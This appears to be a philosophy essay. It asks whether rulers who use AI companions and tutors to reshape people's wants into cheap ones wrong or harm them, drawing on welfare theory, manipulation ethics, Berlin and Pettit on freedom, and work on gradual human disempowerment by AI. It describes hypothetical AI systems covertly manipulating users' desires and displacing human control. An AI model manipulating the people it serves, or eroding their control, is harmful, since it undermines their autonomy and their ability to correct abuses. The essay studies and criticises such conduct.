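Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes life, health, bodily integrity, education and the use of the imagination, practical reason, play, friendship, political liberty, and the right to hold property and seek work. In choosing basic political principles, she deliberately counts habit-formed preferences for items on the list but gives no weight to habit-formed preferences against them.

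Nussbaum thinks Elster needs such a list. Children who wish they could fly like birds eventually drop the idea and are probably better off, and Nussbaum herself gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. These changes look just like the fox's. She thinks it was bad for feudal peasants to stop hoping for political equality because they had a right to it. She and Dorsey at least agree that adaptation alone does not make a want suspect.

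Nussbaum's list plainly covers three of the six wants that the rulers remove (study, useful work and an uncensored press), and it probably covers travel and bringing up one's own children, but it doesn't cover the house by the sea. So Nussbaum could say, without consulting the woman's new wants, that want replacement deprives the woman of several things that matter and one that doesn't.

But Nussbaum's list of capabilities protects opportunities and leaves people free to ignore them, so rulers might keep the university open and train everyone not to want to go. Nussbaum has a partial answer, because she thinks a capability requires an inner capacity as well as an external opportunity. A girl whose tutor has made it impossible for her to consider studying therefore lacks the capability. The case is much harder if she could consider studying but has learned to find it dull.

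Nussbaum admits that people's wants played some part in drawing up her list of central capabilities, and she raises the worry that any regime could justify itself by pointing to desires it had formed. She replies that human personality has a structure that culture can weaken but not remove. She cites the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that nobody can argue a hungry man out of his hunger. She also thinks that people who gain these capabilities don't want to give them up, and none of the women she describes would choose to return to illiteracy. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she met severely malnourished women with no reliable clean water who had apparently never resented these conditions. After a government programme taught them about their situation, they protested to officials and demanded water, electricity and a health visitor.

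She concludes that regimes that thwart these desires tend to be unstable. That offers little protection in the AI scenario, where discontented people would have no leverage. Her evidence also comes from women who were gaining knowledge and options, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a sustained effort in the opposite direction by tutors and companions that were always with them. John Stuart Mill, whom she quotes, thought men had made such an effort against women, using the whole of education to secure their "sentiments" as well as their obedience. It worked well enough to last for centuries, though it didn't work on every woman.

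The Andhra Pradesh programme poses another problem for critics of manufactured contentment. A government set out to change what poor women wanted, and it succeeded. If that was good, the fact that a powerful body shaped a want cannot be enough to discredit the want.

### Four tests, applied to a mother and a daughter

Philosophers have proposed several ways to pick out the wants or satisfactions that count toward welfare. Suppose the woman with ten wants was an adult when the rulers took over, and an AI companion has spent ten years talking her out of six of them and into six that are cheap to satisfy. Her daughter was born later. AI tutors and companions have raised the daughter from infancy, and she has never wanted anything except food, warmth, medical care, music and the six cheap things.

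The Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner argued in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) that welfare is authentic happiness. A person is happy, roughly, if she endorses her life or finds it fulfilling, and her happiness is authentic if it is informed and autonomous. To be informed, she needs to know only what would change how she feels about her life. If the mother would be upset to learn what her companion was doing, her happiness is not informed. The daughter might hear the whole story and not mind, because the tutors also taught her what to care about. Bognar objects in *Authentic Happiness* (2010) that Sumner's conditions of authenticity lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism. That might matter in the daughter's case, because the less the conditions require beyond her own reaction, the easier it is for her tutors to satisfy them.

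So Sumner has to rely on autonomy. He excludes happiness that results from indoctrination, programming or brainwashing, and the daughter's upbringing sounds like all three. But if inauthentic happiness does not count as welfare, a child gains nothing from enjoying her music, which is hard to believe.

In a 1991 paper, *Autonomy and Personal History*, the American philosopher John Christman judged wants by how they arose. He proposed that a want is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it, provided that her reflection is minimally rational and nothing is inhibiting it. The mother probably fails this test. Had someone shown her the companion's ten-year plan on the first day, she would have rejected it. Her daughter could read the full record of her own schooling and approve of every lesson. Christman can answer that the tutors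 have inhibited her reflection, and often that would be true. But if they taught her to reason well about everything, including her own education, and she still approved, she would pass the test, which is the result skilful tutors would aim for.

Breakey describes a case that raises the opposite problem. Amy's parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent and forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child. She is now an adult, free of them, and loves the game. She might well resent how the want arose, but taking tennis away would harm her. Christman was offering a theory of autonomy, and Amy's case suggests that it can't also serve as a theory of welfare.

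Ben Colburn, a British philosopher, argued in 2011 that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because they involve covert influence, meaning that the person cannot be aware of what explains the want. The mother's wants would not be autonomous if the companion's methods worked only while she didn't notice them. But rulers need not hide anything. Huxley's World State takes students on tours of the nurseries, and adults who know about sleep-teaching still believe what it taught them. If the daughter's tutors publish their curriculum and she stays content after reading it, their influence is not covert in Colburn's sense.

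In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader, who writes on feminism and development, picks out preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and that people would probably revise if they examined them under better conditions. She gave up trying to define the problem as a failure of autonomy, so nobody has to prove that a person's will is not her own. This suits her purpose, because she wants aid workers to reason with poor women rather than dismiss them as dupes.

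On Khader's approach, the daughter's love of a serial is harmless in itself. Her indifference to learning might be harmful, depending on how much basic flourishing requires, but a healthy, sociable girl may already have most of what it requires. The requirement that people would revise the preference can be tested. With the rulers' permission, researchers could give a few hundred girls like her other teachers, foreign books and a year abroad, and see what they wanted afterwards.

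### Parents shape wants too

Every test that judges a want by its origin faces the same objection. A child gets her language, religion, taste in food and idea of a good life from people she didn't choose, mostly before she can reason about them. If a powerful person's influence is enough to discredit a want, then hardly anyone's satisfaction measures their welfare. Otherwise, anyone who discounts wants formed by rulers must explain how rulers differ from parents. Saying that parents teach while rulers program does not explain the difference, because those words already imply that only the parents' influence is legitimate.

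One response is to remove the influence of upbringing altogether. Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, proposed counting only desires that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", a long course of reflection on the facts without praise, authority or evaluative language. He expected it to remove prejudices such as an aversion to marrying someone of another race. Nussbaum objects that an untaught child might also lack an aversion to cruelty or any concern for the poor. Brandt's method would either remove those attitudes too or keep them by relying on values it is meant to exclude.

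Motive does not reliably separate the wants that measure welfare from those that don't, though it seems a more natural place to draw the line. Parents usually want what is good for the child, whereas the rulers want a population that is cheap to keep. But Amy's parents had bad motives and used bad methods, and her love of tennis still counts. Devoted parents can also instil ambitions that make a child miserable for life.

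Amy's case is reassuring because her parents later stopped shaping her wants. She has since lived among people who don't care about tennis, she could have quit, and nobody is working to maintain the want. Even while parents are in charge, they compete with schoolmates, grandparents, books and neighbours. Rulers who own the tutors, the companions and the press have no competitors and never need to stop. One can check for this difference without first deciding whether tennis or serials are worth wanting. The difference is one of degree, and some closed sects come fairly close to the rulers. That seems the right result, since many people distrust contentment that has been tested only inside such a sect.

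A second difference is that the daughter's wants follow the rulers' costs. If serials became expensive to make and university places became cheap, the rulers' tutors would start teaching girls to love study. So when she gets everything she wants, this shows only that the rulers supply whatever is cheap. Poor parents who teach a child to be satisfied with little do something similar, and Sen would say that the child's satisfaction is also weak evidence of welfare. So this distinction doesn't assume that parents are innocent.

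This argument won't persuade Heathwood, who holds that welfare consists of satisfied wants. But people who treat satisfaction as evidence of something else, including most governments that survey it, should accept that it is poor evidence when the body being assessed also sets the wants.

### Judging a change by the old wants or the new ones

A change in someone's wants raises a puzzle about welfare even when nobody has manipulated them. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve describes Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school, lose his interest in art and become a successful banker. Voorhoeve scores each life between 0 and 1 by how well it satisfies Paul's preferences, including his preferences about which values to have. By Paul's present values, life as a struggling artist scores 0.8 and life as a banker with a banker's values scores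 0.3. By the values he would have as a banker, the banker's life scores 1.

If each life is judged by the values Paul would have while living it, the switch is a gain, from 0.8 to 1. If both are judged by his present values, it is a loss, from 0.8 to 0.3. Voorhoeve thinks both methods are flawed, because the first ignores Paul's interest in deciding what kind of person to become and the second judges a contented banker by values he no longer holds. Since no measure based on preferences fully respects everyone's own view, Voorhoeve suggests a public list of goods that people with different values can recognise.

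He assumes that Paul's change is innocent. He accepts that there may be grounds for keeping the old values as the standard if coercion, oppression or damage to someone's reasoning caused the change. This helps the mother, who had other values before the companion influenced her, but not her daughter, who never had other values.

*The Desire Machine*, which replies to Nozick's thought experiment on behalf of critics of desire theory, shows the same gap with a different case. It imagines minor brain surgery that makes a person want everything that actually happens. Some desire theorists would object to the surgery because the new desires don't grow coherently out of the old ones. But this objection does not rule out that someone who had been in that state all their life would be better off than people outside it, because more of that person's desires would be satisfied.

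The paper's solution is to weight each satisfied desire by how fitting it is, meaning how desirable its object is for that person. In the ten-wants example, provision would score 9 if all the original wants were fully fitting. Replacement would beat it only if the six new wants were, on average, more than five-sixths as fitting as the old ones. This weighting works for both mother and daughter, but it gives up the idea that a person's good depends only on her own desires. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, likewise argues that trivially satisfied desires are a problem for desire theories once those theories have to add up satisfactions, and rulers could apparently create many such desires by replacing people's wants with easily satisfied ones.

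### Why the first generation and the next come apart

Parfit had a less drastic way to reject his offer of a harmless addiction with a guaranteed daily injection. He suggested counting only a person's global preferences, those about her whole life or a large part of it considered as a whole. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, however many cravings it satisfied. The mother could likewise prefer a life without her six new wants, at least until her companion changed her global preferences too.

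Other philosophers deny that creating a want and then satisfying it benefits anyone. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Christoph Fehige defends a version of this view that he calls antifrustrationism. He argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. In his example, someone paints the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. Kate now has one more satisfied preference, but Fehige thinks she is no better off.

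Fehige's antifrustrationism gives no credit for satisfying the six easily satisfied wants, which is what a critic of the rulers would hope for. But frustration still counts against a life, and rulers can end it by removing the frustrated want. If only present wants matter, antifrustrationism ranks want reduction above provision, because the woman who keeps her old wants never gets her house by the sea. To use Fehige's idea against the rulers, a critic must add that a want they have removed still counts as frustrated.

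In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, Michael St. Jules defends a view that protects existing wants more directly. St. Jules adapts a story by the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines himself happily married, with close friends and a love of philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon all of it and live alone reading science, and he would be even happier and more satisfied. St. Jules holds that if Arneson prefers not to take the pill, taking it would be worse for him, because gains to his new attitudes cannot make up for losses to his old ones.

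The general principle is that satisfying people's preferences is good, but creating new satisfied preferences is neutral. St. Jules calls this a preference-affecting view. On one version, only preferences that already exist count, and on another, only those that will exist whatever one chooses.

A critic might say that Arneson is neglecting his future self, like someone who won't save for old age. St. Jules replies that old age comes whether or not someone saves for it, whereas the attitudes the pill would create will never exist if Arneson refuses it, so he neglects nobody by refusing. Another critic might say that the two sets of attitudes are too different to compare. St. Jules replies that there would then be no reason to prevent the manipulation either.

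On this view, the rulers clearly harm the mother, because they stopped meeting her six original wants and satisfying the six replacements counts for nothing. The daughter had no wants about study or serials when the rulers planned her education, and the ones she later formed depended on their plan. The view excludes those wants too, and since she had no earlier ones for the plan to frustrate, it is neutral about the plan as far as she is concerned.

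| Person | Wants that count | Provision | Want reduction | Want replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Her ten original wants, met minus unmet | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Mother | Unmet wants only, including any the rulers removed | −1 | −6 | −6 |
| Mother or daughter | Unmet wants only, out of those she has now | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Daughter | Only wants she would have under all three policies | 4 | 4 | 4 |

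The mother's original wants are a reasonable standard for judging whether the rulers kept their promise, because those were the wants she had when the rulers made it.

The tie in the daughter's row depends on the assumption that only four wants would appear under every upbringing. If Nussbaum is right that people in every culture also want mobility and the use of their reason, the daughter would have some of these wants too, and rulers who frustrated them would be harming her. According to Breakey, people who lose all control over their lives tend to sink into helplessness rather than come to like their situation, which suggests that some need for control survives conditioning. Psychologists would have to find out how many such wants there are and whether AI tutors could remove them.

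Until then, a preference-affecting objection to the daughter's education has to rest mostly on her mother's preferences. The mother originally wanted to bring up her children as she thinks best. While she still wants this, handing the girl to the rulers' tutors frustrates that want, and so is wrong on this view for the mother's sake. But if the companion has talked her out of it before the girl's lessons begin, even this objection is unavailable on the version that counts only existing preferences.

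## The view that contented subjects are wronged or deprived even if they feel well

The daughter in the ten-wants example likes her life, and she had no earlier wants that the rulers could have frustrated. Critics can still object that the rulers wronged her by manipulating her, that she is unfree, or that a world of people like her falls far short of what humanity could have achieved. None of these objections requires that she feel bad. Even Heathwood could accept the first two without changing his theory of welfare.

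### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or corrupting a person's reasoning. Philosophers disagree about how it does this, especially in cases where rulers openly shape people's wants.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. They imagine a man who loves martinis but should not drink. If his friends keep putting fine martinis in front of him until he gives in, he knows what they are doing, so they have tempted him but not manipulated him. Suppose instead that his friends, knowing he worries about his weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, and he decides to stay sober. He has made a better decision, but they have manipulated him because he did not know they were influencing it.

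The AI companion that spent ten years changing the mother's wants fits this definition if she didn't know its purpose. It could fit even if the rulers told people that companions influence them. Susser and colleagues imagine that graphic warnings on cigarette packs exist because the alcohol industry paid off officials. Smokers would see the pictures but be wrong about why they were there, so the influence would still be hidden. Likewise, the mother might know that her companion recommends simple pleasures but wrongly assume that it does so for her sake. The definition would no longer apply if the rulers also announced that they were saving money on universities and the companion's methods still worked.

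In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that people often manipulate each other openly. In one case, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, a woman who works in online marketing notices advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but she starts to doubt her plan not to have children.

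Susser and colleagues say that the target of an open guilt trip or temptation either can't resist it and is coerced, or can resist it and acts on bad reasons. Neither description fits the marketer very well, since nobody threatened her and she doesn't regard an advertisement as a reason to have a child. Klenk adds that if manipulation must be hidden, a salesman's trick stops being manipulation whenever the customer sees through it. That requirement puts too much of the responsibility on the customer.

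Another approach looks at the state of mind that the manipulator tries to produce. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulators try to make people fall short of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that a belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Noggle has since extended the theory to cover pressure that makes people act against their better judgement, which would explain why many guilt trips are manipulative.

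Under this theory, rulers can manipulate people even if they are open about their methods. In the 1996 version, the relevant ideals are the manipulator's own, so rulers who sincerely thought that a serial was as worthwhile as a degree would not be manipulating a girl by teaching her to prefer serials. Rulers who sent their own children to university probably would be. Barnhill avoids this result by using objective ideals, but critics must then establish that study is more worth wanting than serials.

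Klenk looks instead at how the manipulator chooses a method. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method will show her any reasons she may have for it. Klenk first called this "careless" influence but later preferred "indifference", because, as Klenk notes in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. This account covers the secret companion, the announced one and tutors with a published curriculum, provided the rulers just choose whatever works.

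Manipulation may also cover software that tries out different messages and keeps the ones that produce the desired behaviour, even if nobody intended to trick the user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such a system could count as manipulative if its designers took too little care over how it influences people. Susser and colleagues, by contrast, hold that someone must intend the influence to be hidden.

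Klenk's account fits AI rulers best, but it makes manipulation so common that showing that an act is manipulative doesn't show that it is wrong. By this definition, parents manipulate small children whenever they choose a method because it works rather than because it helps the child understand. Klenk suspects that this is often permissible.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Google DeepMind researchers who have run experiments on AI manipulation say that manipulation always involves process harm, because it tries to subvert a person's ability to deliberate (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). They say it involves outcome harm only if it changes what she believes or does in a way that is against her interests.

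Whether the mother suffers outcome harm depends on the theory of welfare. On Heathwood's sum, she eventually gains from having her wants replaced if the new ones are as strong as the old, but on Nussbaum's view she loses several things that matter. The process harm is the same on both views.

This distinction can affect what the law prohibits. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. If regulators measured harm by user satisfaction, they might find nothing to ban in an AI companion that left everyone content.

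A hedonist may object to calling the process a harm if it causes no pain, but the critic can call it a wrong instead. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary and puts it back may leave her no worse off, but he has still wronged her. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture and pictures even though a decorator might do it better, because he cares about making the choice as well as about how the room looks.

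### Manipulation with good intentions

Manipulating people may wrong them even if their rulers sincerely want them to be happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Many people would forgive him but still think it better if he had found an honest way to help. This suggests that manipulation is "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act, though something more important can outweigh it. On the philosopher Massimo Renzo's account, Irving cares about Tonya's happiness but wrongs her by imposing it on her as a goal instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

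Several philosophers think this is too strict. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since romance often depends on it. Shlomo Cohen says that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people routinely use it to put each other at ease. These are good points about couples and dinner guests, who can manipulate each other in return or leave. They don't carry over easily to rulers who control all of their subjects' companions and whom nobody can influence in return.

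Sophie Gibert's objection is harder to answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself and is wrong only when the manipulator violates some other right. On her view, a critic would have to name the right the rulers violated. If the rulers promised the mother that they would meet the wants she had at the time, she can point to that promise. They made the daughter no promise, so she would need a more general right, such as a right not to have others tamper with her mind.

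Even if good intentions and great need can excuse manipulation, they excuse little of what the rulers did to the mother. The rulers removed six of her wants, but they had an honest alternative, since under provision they could have met five of them. They couldn't afford the sixth, a house by the sea, but they could have told her why and let her come to terms with it.

### Every society forms its children

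The objection that parents also shape their children's wants applies to the charge of manipulation too. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as getting a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do, but a newborn has no inclinations about universities. If the daughter's tutors wronged her by shaping her wants, all parents seem to wrong their children.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice, by arguing that some influence being unavoidable doesn't excuse every deliberate use of it. Passengers on a packed subway train can't help bumping into each other, but a man on his way to a job interview may not use this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. This reply is correct but doesn't go far enough, because parents also shape their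 children deliberately.

Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulation from broad social pressure, such as telling girls that medicine doesn't suit women. Online manipulators use what they know about each person to target them, and it is easy to see who benefits. AI tutors would combine the two, because they could discourage a whole generation of girls from studying while tailoring the message to each one, and the rulers would keep the savings. But good parents also know their child's weaknesses and tailor what they say, so targeting alone doesn't make an upbringing wrong.

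The American philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a more useful standard in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He used the term "rights-in-trust" for adult rights that other people can violate while the person is still a child. A two-month-old baby can't walk down the street, but anyone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to do so. Feinberg applied the idea to Amish parents who wanted to end their children's schooling early, and wrote that an education which fits a child for only one way of life permanently closes off the others. The child's later contentment would not answer the complaint that others made choices for her before she could make them herself.

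Critics have replied that no upbringing leaves every future open. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day will not also become a champion swimmer, and one who tries a little of everything may never care deeply about anything. So the right can't be a right to as many options as possible. A more modest version requires that a child learn enough, and see enough of other lives, to be able to leave the one her parents chose. Devout or musical families can meet this standard without giving up what they care about. The rulers fail it if they never teach the daughter what a university student needs to know and have no university for her to attend.

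They might pass in the case that was hard for Nussbaum, where the daughter is well taught and the university is open, but she has learned to find study dull. As an adult she would approve of her education. Feinberg saw that this approval proves little, because the upbringing produced the adult who gives it. He answered that children have temperaments and leanings almost from the start, and that parents who follow these let the child take a growing part in making herself. If the daughter was a curious child and her tutors trained the curiosity out of her because it was expensive, they did not follow her leanings. The argument would fail only if she had never had any curiosity to remove, which is what Huxley's technicians try to ensure by starting work on the embryo.

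### Becoming free by wanting less

The second complaint is that the daughter is unfree, whether or not anyone manipulated her. Isaiah Berlin (1969) pointed out in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture he first gave in 1958, that if people were free whenever nothing stopped them from doing what they want, they could become free by wanting less. A tyrant or "hidden persuader" who conditioned his subjects to lose their original wishes would then have liberated them. Berlin thought this absurd. Such a ruler may make people feel free, but he has created the opposite of political freedom.

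Berlin made the same point about the Stoics. He compared giving up one's desires to escaping the pain of a wounded leg by cutting it off instead of healing it. Giving up desires may bring serenity, but Berlin did not see how it could make anyone more free. He later admitted that he had carelessly described liberty as the absence of obstacles to a person's desires, and corrected this to the absence of obstacles to possible choices, including those the person doesn't want to make.

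Berlin often described freedom in terms of open doors, so that a woman is free to the extent that doors are open to her, even if she never goes through them. He called this "negative" liberty and contrasted it with "positive" liberty, or being one's own master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains that someone who can't control a passion she would rather be rid of is unfree in the positive sense, even if every door is open. The mother might be unfree in this way if she resented her craving for the serial. But rulers could exploit the idea by claiming to have freed her from restless ambitions and put her in control of herself. Berlin distrusted positive liberty largely because rulers could use it to justify coercion.

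Berlin opens the lecture by observing that where people agree about the ends of life, only technical questions remain. Rulers who shape everyone's wants can create that agreement. Elsewhere in the same collection, according to EBSCO's *Four Essays on Liberty by Isaiah Berlin*, he describes governments that deal with demands for liberty by removing the desire for it. They aim for a society where nobody raises disturbing questions because nobody can conceive of them. *Brave New World* is one of the examples.

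### The warden and the open doors

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit turned this argument against Berlin in *The instability of freedom as noninterference* (2011). The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that a person's choice is free if the option he prefers is open to him. If Hobbes were right, a prisoner who wanted to leave could free himself by coming to prefer his cell. To avoid this result, Berlin required every option to be open, not just the one a person prefers.

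Suppose the warden will unlock any door for a prisoner he likes. If freedom required only open doors, the prisoner could free himself by flattering the warden. IEET's *Freedom*, a commentary on the paper, calls this the ingratiation argument. Pettit thinks becoming free by pleasing a master is as absurd as becoming free by adapting to him. He concludes that freedom requires both that the doors are open and that no doorkeeper has the power to close them. Anyone who lives under such unchecked power is dominated, even if its holder never uses it.

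Pettit illustrates this with Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald lets her do almost anything she likes. He forbids her to eat macaroons, but she eats them in secret. She still depends on his permission, because the law and customs of the time would support him if he changed his mind.

The three theories give different results for the woman with ten wants. There are sixteen things she might do or have, including the six cheap ones that replace her old wants. The example assumes the rulers would supply the cheap ones to anybody who asked.

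| What freedom requires | Provision | Want reduction | Want replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes: the options she wants are open | 9 of 10 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 |
| Berlin: all options are open, wanted or not | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Pettit: nobody has the power to close the options | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Berlin thought that any count of open doors could only be rough, since some doors matter much more than others. But on his view the rulers clearly make the woman less free when they close universities, and changing what she wants doesn't make up for it.

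On Pettit's view, rulers who met nine wants out of goodwill would also dominate their people, because they could stop tomorrow and nobody could prevent them. Domination is therefore a strong objection to the AI scenario as a whole, but it seems at first a weak one to manufactured contentment in particular. Yet changing people's wants makes domination harder to end, even if it doesn't make them more dominated today. A government need not dominate its people if they have real control over it, and they exercise that control by noticing abuses and objecting to them. A population that kept its old wants would at least notice if the universities closed, and might win back some leverage, while one that no longer cared would have little reason to try.

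Philosophers closer to Berlin's view, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, have a serious objection to Pettit. They argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so the woman loses almost none if the rulers are almost certain never to close a door. Pettit can reply that the prisoner who charms his warden also makes interference unlikely, and that he finds it absurd to count this as freedom. He proposes an "eyeball test", under which free people can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference. The daughter may feel no fear, but she has reason for it because she depends on people who could ruin her life and answer to nobody.

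The daughter did not choose to give up liberty for contentment, and this weakens the argument that she has a good bargain. A defender of contentment could base that argument on Berlin, who insisted that liberty and happiness are different things and that people sometimes have to give up some of one to get more of the other. The defender could then grant that she is unfree and still argue that her happiness makes up for it.

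### A future of little value that people want

The third complaint concerns humanity's whole future. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) counts any event that locks humanity into a bad set of futures as an existential catastrophe. This could happen through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

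Ord divides such dystopias by how many of the people in them want them. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, gives examples of each:

- **Undesired dystopia:** nobody wants it. In a story by the blogger Scott Alexander, everyone must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks the rules. Everybody hates the system, but nobody dares to stop first.
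- **Enforced dystopia:** some people want it and impose it on the rest, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. North Korea is arguably a local example.
- **Desired dystopia:** most people want it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a brilliant civilisation of digital minds that insist their lives are worth living, though none of them is conscious.

Bostrom's example is a world without feeling, which is easy to see as worthless. Under manufactured contentment, the subjects really do feel content, so it is harder to see why their world would be worthless. The classification also depends on what people want, which the rulers control. If the rulers closed the universities while most people still wanted them, they would create an enforced dystopia. Ten years of persuasion by AI companions could turn it into a desired one while the universities stayed closed. This would probably make recovery less likely,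 since few people would want it.

People could also lose control of their future without any rulers planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the argument about lost leverage to economies and cultures as well as governments. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work better, competition pushes out any firm or government that keeps relying on people. In the worst case, people can no longer afford food or land. In the milder case, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, they may live comfortably on investments or a basic income while AI systems direct more and more of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues say this would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if living standards never fell below today's, because humanity could no longer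 direct resources towards the ends it chose.

Kulveit and colleagues mostly discuss AI systems taking over from people, whereas in the scenario considered here a few human rulers would still decide where resources went. The loss would be similar for everyone else. But Kulveit and colleagues define a well-aligned society as one that gives people what they want, and by that definition, changing people's wants to match what they get would produce a perfectly aligned society. The loss they describe must therefore be the loss of control itself, or of the better things people might have done with it, rather than unsatisfied wants.

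### How the verdict depends on the moral theory

Suppose that everyone in a permanently contented world has a pleasant life with no suffering, worth 10 units of happiness, and that the same resources could have given each person 100. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, would say that the rulers had wasted nine-tenths of the possible happiness. According to the EA Forum, a classical utilitarian could even call it a dystopia if everyone lived forever like the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because a world designed for positive experience could be so much better. The utilitarian therefore agrees with critics of manufactured contentment that the rulers have done something wrong, but objects only that they produced too little happiness, and might be satisfied if they used stronger methods.

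Suffering-focused ethics, by contrast, gives priority to preventing suffering. Neither world contains any, so the purest version of this view implies that nothing has gone wrong. Fehige's antifrustrationism implies the same if no present want is unmet. Someone who accepts an objective-list theory would check whether people still had knowledge, friendship and achievement. She might see a grave loss if they had stopped learning, but a smaller one if they still had good friends and brought up their own children. So anyone who calls a contented world a catastrophe needs to explain what is missing from it.

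### The reply that nobody is worse off

One could also reply that, even if a better future was possible, it is unclear who has lost anything. The people in the contented world may live as well as people do now, or better. Those who would have lived in the better future will never exist, so they can't be deprived of anything. If a loss must be a loss for somebody, there seems to be no loss.

This reply is weakest for people who were alive when the rulers took over. Even if they are no worse off than before, they may be worse off than they could have been. If a lawyer steals an inheritance that a woman never knew about, her bank balance doesn't fall, but she is poorer than she should have been. The mother could have had nine of her ten original wants met, but the rulers chose not to meet five of those nine.

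The reply is much stronger for later generations, because large social changes affect who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or so, perhaps nobody alive under the rulers would have been born if the rulers had chosen provision. If those people's lives are worth living, they can't say that the rulers made them worse off. Parfit raised the same difficulty about a community that uses up its resources. Its members live slightly better for a while, but their distant descendants live much worse than people would have lived under a more careful policy. Those descendants would not have existed under that policy. Parfit concluded that depleting the resources is bad even if it is worse for nobody, and most people find it hard to disagree. Anyone who agrees can't dismiss the loss of a better future merely because no contented person has suffered it.

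## Whether rulers would gain by changing wants instead of meeting them

The objections to manufactured contentment would matter much less if no ruler had a reason to produce it. Rulers with very capable AI might find it easier to give people what they ask for, because changing what a whole population wants takes years of work by schools, media and companions.

### A model of the rulers' costs

Suppose that a population's satisfaction equals its provision minus its aspirations, both measured in the same units. People have 70 units and aspire to 100, and the rulers want to close the gap of 30 at the lowest cost. Each extra unit of provision costs them 2, while lowering aspirations by a unit costs 1. Meeting people's wants would therefore cost 60, and lowering them would cost only 30. But if AI cuts the cost of provision to 0.1 a unit, meeting the wants would cost 3, a tenth of the cost of lowering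 them.

This version ignores that people tend to want more as they are given more. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) cites research finding that at least two-thirds of the benefit of a higher income wears off within about a year, because people come to expect more. If provision works the same way and loses two-thirds of its benefit, each extra unit closes only a third of a unit of the gap, and the rulers have to supply 90 units instead of 30. AI might also reduce the resources needed to shape what people want.

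| Assumptions | Cost of meeting wants | Cost of lowering aspirations |
|---|---|---|
| Provision costs 2, shaping costs 1 | 60 | 30 |
| Provision costs 0.1, shaping costs 1 | 3 | 30 |
| Provision costs 2, shaping costs 1, aspirations rise with provision | 180 | 30 |
| Provision costs 0.1, shaping costs 1, aspirations rise with provision | 9 | 30 |
| Provision costs 0.1, shaping costs 0.1, aspirations rise with provision | 9 | 3 |

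Shaping is again the better option for the rulers on the last line, but it saves them only 6, compared with 30 on the first. Rulers with a few scruples, or a slight fear that the shaping would go wrong, might well give up that saving and meet people's wants instead. The figures also assume that persuasion works reliably and that lowered aspirations stay low.

### Rich rulers, and rulers who need nobody

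A sceptic can use the second line of the table to argue that AI rulers would never bother to shape wants. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the case for abundance in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a January 2026 post aimed at well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear joining a "permanent underclass". He thinks it unlikely that a few oligarchs will capture everything, but says his readers would be fine even if they did. He points out that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, and jokes that the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

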